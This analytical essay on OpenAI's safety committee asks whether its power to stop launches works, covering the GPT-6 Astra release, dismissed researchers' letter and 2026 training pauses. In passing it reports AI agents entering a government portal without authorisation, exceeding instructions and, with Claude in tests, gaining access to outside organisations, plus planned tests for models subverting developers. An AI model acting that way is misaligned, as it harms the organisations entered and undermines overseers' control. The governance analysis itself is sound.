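OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after it had discovered the Medicare access and before it told the government. The access in June presumably involved an earlier model, and OpenAI may have had good evidence that Astra's safeguards would prevent a repeat. But a director considering the release would have wanted to know that one of the company's systems had entered a government portal and that nobody had noticed for weeks. If the SSC knew, it could have asked what had changed and still approved the release. Otherwise, it reviewed the company's most dangerous model without one of the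 most relevant facts the company had. Paul Christiano joined the committee the week after the release began, so he could not have asked the question beforehand.

### A letter from three researchers

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three researchers who had left OpenAI, wrote to its directors and safety committees about their concerns and published the letter on X, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relays CNBC. They asked the company to suspend work on models that would make AI systems harder to monitor. In September all three had publicly called for slower development or warned about its dangers.

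OpenAI had ended their employment but denied that their safety concerns were the reason. It said it agreed with the letter's central principle, that people must remain able to monitor the most advanced models, and said it was investing heavily in this.

The letter shows that employees can reach directors without a standing reporting line, though these three also published it, which suggests they doubted a private letter would be enough. It is unclear how the committee responded. Agreement in principle doesn't answer a request to suspend particular work, and a director would want to know whether OpenAI was developing any model of the kind the researchers described.

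The committee also had reason to investigate the dismissals. OpenAI's explanation may be accurate, but it came from the managers whom the letter implicitly criticised. Other employees will judge from the dismissals whether it is safe to write to a director. An inquiry by the SSC, with its own lawyer and access to the personnel files, would be more convincing than a company's post on X, and would also benefit the managers if it cleared them.

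### Who stopped, and who went ahead

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all slowed some work in 2026. The table shows who was responsible for each slowdown, according to the public record. "Unclear" means that the question is open and a committee may have played a part.

| Decision | What came before it | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | The Hugging Face break-in | Unclear |
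| OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September | OpenAI found that Astra had met its Critical threshold for cyber capability | Unclear; the formal decision belongs to the chief executive or his delegate |
| OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September | Agents had exceeded their instructions | Unclear |
| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | The model did not stay reliably within its authorisation | Researchers, who raised the concerns; the head of safety systems explained the decision |
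| Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training in August | Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests | Unclear |
| Meta delayed its Muse model | Concerns over safety and security | Mark Zuckerberg, who announced the delay |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most informative case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between giving up too easily and persisting through every obstacle, which may lead a model to do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models and, it seems, was too willing to exceed its instructions.

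Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. If that is right, the bad news reached people who could stop the release, and they did. Advocates of leaving the decision with the chief executive can fairly claim this as a success. Jain's explanation did not depend on the High or Critical thresholds, so managers were willing to hold back a model for a fault that their main safety policy does not directly measure.

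It is less clear how much the delay hurt them. OpenAI announced it on a Monday. The next day, Altman was to open the company's developer conference, and AI executives were to meet President Trump about the risks of their products. The company had also just admitted that its agents had accessed American government websites without authorisation. Holding the model back was also good publicity that week, and the case doesn't show what would have happened in a quieter month with a rival about to launch.

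The training pause a few days earlier is harder to assess. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", but did not say who had to be confident. If the SSC had to agree before training restarted, the pause tested the committee's power over development, which is uncertain under OpenAI's agreement with California. If Altman or a research manager could restart training alone, the directors were relying on management to judge when its own precaution had served its purpose. The same question applies to OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's suspension.

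Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay in September while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported. He has enough control over the company to delay a model without persuading anyone, and no director could realistically have forced him to do it.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra deserves as much attention as the decisions to stop, because a committee that approves a risky release after hard questioning has done its work as well as one that refuses. But when a release goes ahead, outsiders can't tell whether the committee questioned and approved it or wasn't involved.

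### Two readings of a quiet committee

The SSC has had the power to stop launches since September 2024, but it has never publicly overruled OpenAI's management. This may be because executives fix the problems they expect the committee to raise before they propose a launch, even if that means proposing it later.

Alternatively, the committee may have power that it doesn't use. Its members may lack the information or time to object, or may not want a fight with a company whose success they share. Stokel-Walker also distinguished between having a legal right to intervene and exercising it.

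The absence of a public overruling is weak evidence about whether the committee's power works in advance or is never used. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the power works in advance, she expects a public overruling to be rare, with perhaps a 5% chance each year. If the committee never uses its power, the chance is zero. The probability of two years without an overruling is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, in the first case and 100% in the second. After two such years, her confidence that the power works in advance falls only from 50% to about 47%.

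Kolter's testimony about two formally requested delays moves the estimate further because it rules out the most extreme version of the second reading. A milder version remains possible, in which the committee gets small delays that management doesn't mind and avoids requesting expensive ones.

The events of 2023 could support either reading, even for D'Angelo, the only SSC member who was on the board then. Executives saw that directors can remove a chief executive without warning, which is a reason to take the SSC seriously. But most of the directors who tried it lost their seats within days, which gives current directors a reason to avoid a confrontation.

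Some internal records would separate the readings much better than public silence does:

| Record | If the power works in advance | If the power goes unused |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts of a launch plan | Dates or safeguards change before the committee meets, and staff give its likely objections as a reason | Plans change little, or change for other reasons |
| The committee's requests for data | Staff run new tests, and some results alter the recommendation | Staff resend existing material and the launch date holds |
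| Disagreements among staff about a release | The committee hears of them and sometimes sides with the more cautious staff | The committee does not hear of them, or always sides with leadership |
| Times at which people learned of an incident | The chair learns soon after the company does | The chair learns after management has decided what to do |

The drafts would be the most direct evidence that managers anticipated the committee's objections, but they are also the easiest to falsify. A manager who knows that someone may later read the file can write "SSC concern" beside a change she was going to make anyway. The record of disagreements is harder to fake because it involves people who wanted different things. Suppose staff had objected to ten releases over two years. If the committee had heard all ten objections and backed three, that would be strong evidence that it uses its power. If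 it had heard only two and backed neither, it would be hard to maintain that managers were changing releases because they expected it to object. An empty record would be ambiguous, since staff who expect to lose may stop objecting.

The incident times are the easiest to collect, because messages and calendars already contain them. For the Hugging Face break-in and the Medicare access, it would be enough to give the dates when an employee first suspected OpenAI's involvement and when Altman, Kolter and the whole committee each heard about it. Publishing those dates would not help an attacker or reveal a trade secret.

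Outside evaluators could provide another check on whether bad news reached directors. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Apollo Research plans to test four claims about OpenAI's models. The claims are that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. If it finds attempted subversion during internal use, the SSC could check whether it already knew by comparing Apollo's report with the papers it had received by the same date.

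People outside the company may eventually get these records. California sued OpenAI in November, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not publish voluntarily. In *Musk v. Altman*, sworn testimony has already revealed more than an interview did. Kolter told the court how many delays the committee had formally requested, about six months after he declined to discuss halted releases in an interview carried in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* OpenAI could publish an updated count every year, along with the length of each delay, without waiting for another lawsuit.
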